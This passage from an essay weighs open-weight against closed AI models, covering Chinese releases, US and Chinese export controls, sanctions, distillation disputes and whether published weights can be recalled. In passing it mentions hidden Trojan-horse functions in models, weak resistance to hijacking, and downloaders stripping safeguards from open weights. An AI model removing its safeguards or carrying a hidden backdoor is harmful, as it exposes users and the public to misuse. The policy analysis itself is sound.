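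A Trojan horse, however, is a harmful function that the maker has hidden on purpose. Lambert wrote soon after R1's release that there was no evidence of one in Chinese models, though he thought the Chinese government could order a developer to add one. CAISI found weak protection against outsiders, which a developer can improve, and political bias, which is harder to separate from the country where the developer works.

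Tests of newer Chinese models support that distinction. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and trickery better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, although it still helped write cyberattacks and answered more sensitive questions about biology than American models did. CAISI also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528 but relatively uncensored in English. A company that uses it only in English might never notice the censorship.

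*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, takes the opposite view to Asay's. It calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security, and notes that at least seven Chinese developers now release capable systems with open weights. On this view, a country extends its reach when its developers publish their models.

### Whether the two contests can be separated

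In practice the two divisions nearly coincide, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese. Raschka found the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that the most-liked models on its platform are no longer mostly American. A business in Europe that chooses Kimi over Claude is choosing both open over closed and Chinese over American, so its decision isn't evidence for either view of the contest.

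OpenAI and Amazon, however, have both published weights while competing with Chinese developers, so American companies do not treat openness as a Chinese cause. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed model in October and published the weights in November. These companies seem to open and close their models as it suits them, which does not fit well with the idea of a contest between two camps.

A company can open its models more easily than it can change its nationality. Moonshot can publish its weights in an afternoon, but it remains subject to Chinese law and to American limits on the chips it can buy. Zemlin's division between open and closed models helps predict prices and who can adapt a model, but it is much less useful for predicting what governments will do, because they regulate companies by location.

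### Transparent and opaque

By July 2026 Zemlin's organisation, the Linux Foundation, had stopped describing the issue as open against closed. Its post *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) urged policymakers to worry less about whether a system is open or closed than about whether it is "transparent and secure" or "opaque and unexamined". The foundation signed the post as an organisation, and Zemlin appears only in a quotation, saying that open source succeeded because it let everyone see, improve and secure the technology they rely on.

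The foundation was announcing that it had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia and Microsoft and develops tools for protecting AI systems. A week earlier it had signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Cisco, Dell and others. The signatories accepted that open weights carry risks, but asked governments to respond by strengthening open development instead of prohibiting it. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so its support fits Zemlin's prediction that the company would gain from openness.

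The foundation conceded more than Zemlin had in February 2025, acknowledging that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions can be hard to trace. It argued mainly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It cited Hugging Face, whose staff could not use closed models to deal with a cyberattack and relied on open ones.

Publishing weights does not make a model transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. The British and American institutes, meanwhile, tested several closed models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A closed model that independent experts have studied closely may be less opaque than a widely downloaded open-weight model that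 nobody has checked.

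## Whether governments can stop the spread of open models

Zemlin compared open technology to rain, which no government can stop, and added that attempts to halt science have never worked for long. His argument is stronger for some kinds of control than for others. A government can try to control at least four things, and R1 gives an example of each:

- **Chips.** DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits.
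- **Closed weights.** Until 20 January 2025 only DeepSeek had R1's weights, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to keep them.
- **Published weights.** After that date anyone could download a copy, and people did so millions of times.
- **Dealings with named people and companies.** A government can forbid its citizens to work with DeepSeek or pay it, even if they already have R1.

Zemlin's comparison with rain fits published weights, and he may have meant only those, since he wrote about technology already "in the hands of the community". But a government that wants to slow another country's AI industry, or keep a dangerous model out of circulation, can use the other three.

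His claim about history also depends on what counts as working "for long". Even if a ban failed after two years, a government might think the delay was worthwhile, because two years is a long time in AI.

### Published weights

Zemlin could have used encryption as a historical example. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1995 Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had MIT Press print its source code as a book because the US Constitution protects books as free speech. *Open and controlled* (2026), an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, describes how American courts then recognised encryption code as a form of expression. From 2000 the Commerce Department let developers publish such code without waiting for a licence.

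This supports Zemlin, but the controls failed partly because judges ruled against them. A country whose courts did not protect publication could have kept them longer. It is also unclear whether an American court would treat a model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read, as speech.

US export rules now contain a broader exemption for published material. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) quotes the regulation, which exempts unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An American company would not have needed an export licence to publish R1 under the same MIT licence.

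The Biden administration kept this exemption when it first tried to control AI models themselves. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced a week before R1's release, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that open-weight models were left out, however large. R1 would have escaped even as a closed model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so for R1's base model:

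6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The framework also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so each strong open release could have freed some closed models from control. Officials seem to have agreed with Zemlin that there was little point in restricting what anyone could download.

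The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A month later, Zemlin told reporters in Hong Kong that open source was "exempt from export control rules". That was broadly right as a summary of American law, but the government could change the exemption. The Linux Foundation's guide describes such a change only as "a major shift in existing policy".

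A change in the law could not erase existing copies of R1, but it could require American websites to stop hosting a model and American cloud companies to stop offering it. Few businesses would build a product on a model they could not legally pass on. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models from particular countries. The White House decided against such bans, and its framework for reviewing advanced models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

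### Sanctions on people and companies

American sanctions limit Zemlin's argument because, unlike export controls, they often apply even when the technology is public. His own organisation explained this in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), a guide to the sanctions published on 29 January, probably the week he wrote his first post. The sanctions forbid most dealings with the people, companies and countries that the Treasury Department targets, and with any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. Developers can break these rules without knowing it.

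The guide distinguishes between receiving code and working with the person who wrote it. American developers can generally accept an unsolicited fix from a sanctioned company and improve it themselves, but if they discuss the fix with the sender, they may be providing a forbidden service. The guide notes that the Treasury has never said clearly how its rules apply to open source.

The issue had become urgent in October 2024, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed eleven Russians from the list of people who maintain parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed the decision. The Russians could still download and change Linux, so the decision had not stopped the spread of open code, which Zemlin compared to rain. But they had lost their formal role in developing it.

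If the United States sanctioned DeepSeek, people would keep their copies of R1. But American customers would probably have to stop paying for DeepSeek's service, and vLLM's American developers could no longer safely work with DeepSeek's engineers on new releases. That would damage the international collaboration Zemlin was celebrating.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019, which means American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled technology. Published code is not controlled, so Huawei can still take part in open-source projects, and it has a representative on the Linux Foundation's board.

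In July 2026 the US government threatened sanctions over distillation. It accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation, and the Linux Foundation urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft.

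The threatened sanctions do not appear to have been imposed. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. But *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not to distillation.

### Closed models and future releases

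Governments can stop a closed model much more easily than an open one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those inside the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. NCUSCR, an American nonprofit that works on relations with China, describes this as the first time the government had treated a frontier model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item.

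The controls lasted a little over two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them after two weeks of work with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). They worked immediately but were crude, because they also cut off Americans. They also exposed a gap in Zemlin's argument that distillation makes it extremely hard to keep any AI advance "locked in a bottle". Distillation requires answers from the stronger model, and nobody can collect new ones once its developer has switched it off.

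China has more open-weight models to control. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced ones. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, the ideas included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, whether open or closed.

In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the deployment of some models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and online services. The controls would not cover technology already public, and licensing would be simpler for exports of open-source technology. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while consultation on the rest ran until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another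 Chinese developer, had registered their open releases by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The proposal had not ended open releases by 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could end such releases but has so far decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. Open models win Chinese companies attention and goodwill abroad and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Chinese officials may also think they have time. If American models are about six months ahead, Americans will probably encounter any new danger first, and Beijing can then block the next Chinese release.

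Such a ban would leave every published model in circulation. But models become outdated quickly, and Zemlin's hopes for open AI depend on a steady supply of new ones. By Raschka's figures, without Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model would have been about three months further behind the best closed models. Developers in other countries could replace some of the lost models, so one government acting alone could slow open AI but probably not stop it.

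### Chips

Zemlin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew nearly opposite lessons from DeepSeek. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the industry's steady gains in efficiency. He wrote that developers spend such savings on training better models, so chips remain valuable. He expected the strongest models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought export controls could determine whether China got them. Amodei had an interest in the controls, because they also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

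Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at the RAND Corporation, argued that export controls work with a delay because companies go on using the chips they already have. The United States did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so in his view R1 was a poor test of the tighter rules. He also expected chip shortages to hurt companies when they served many users and ran experiments, even if they could still train one good model.

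DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In May 2026 he told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. He also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage to investors, but his remarks are still evidence against the view that the controls do nothing.

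The usual reply is that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient and open. The efficiency half has a weakness that a simple model makes clear:

effective computing power = chips × efficiency

A country with 5% of the chips would need to be 20 times as efficient to catch up. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them on their much larger supply of chips. The more open DeepSeek is, the less its efficiency can make up for having fewer chips.

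The half of the argument about openness is more convincing because, as Shao and Graylin argue, publishing a model lets other companies supply the computing power. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a hedge against American controls that also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide use of open models also speeds up their improvement. Chip controls do little to prevent such use, because using a model takes far less computing power than training one.

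But Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their models' weights. A director at Z.ai said that R1's fame had changed the minds of the company's leaders, and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's closed service anyway. If the chip shortage drives openness, the companies with the most computing power should be the most closed. ByteDance does keep its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. But Alibaba published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models, and large cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep models closed whatever their chip supply.

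A new American rule may be a better test of whether governments can stop the spread of open models. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay the model further.

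These are forecasts from unnamed people. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, that would support Amodei's view, provided researchers can separate the effect of losing access to chips from the effect of losing access to distillation. If the gap stays the same and Chinese developers need less and less computing power relative to American ones to reach a given score, the claim that shortages make developers more efficient would look much stronger.

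### Releases that nobody can undo

The permanence of published weights is also the main safety argument against publishing them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. If someone discovered that R1 gave dangerous help with a weapon, DeepSeek could fix its own service and publish a safer version, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded. Those people could also remove any safeguards DeepSeek had added.

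Some Chinese scholars have drawn the same conclusion. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. Amodei took a milder position in 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that he supported mandatory safety testing for all models but did not want to ban open-weight models outright. For an open-weight model, the tests would have to come before publication to be of much use.

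The Linux Foundation replied in July 2026 that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the foundation's main example, the attack on Hugging Face. Closed tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the Hugging Face staff's analysis. The staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

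That is an advantage of open weights, but closed developers could offer some of it by giving trusted defenders access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did something similar when it first limited its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the model, whereas publishing weights gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time.

The reply also works better for software than for biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can often repair it within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Webster points out that attackers also need skill and resources, and that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. This makes misuse of the largest models less likely for now, but the weights will still be available when the hardware is cheaper.
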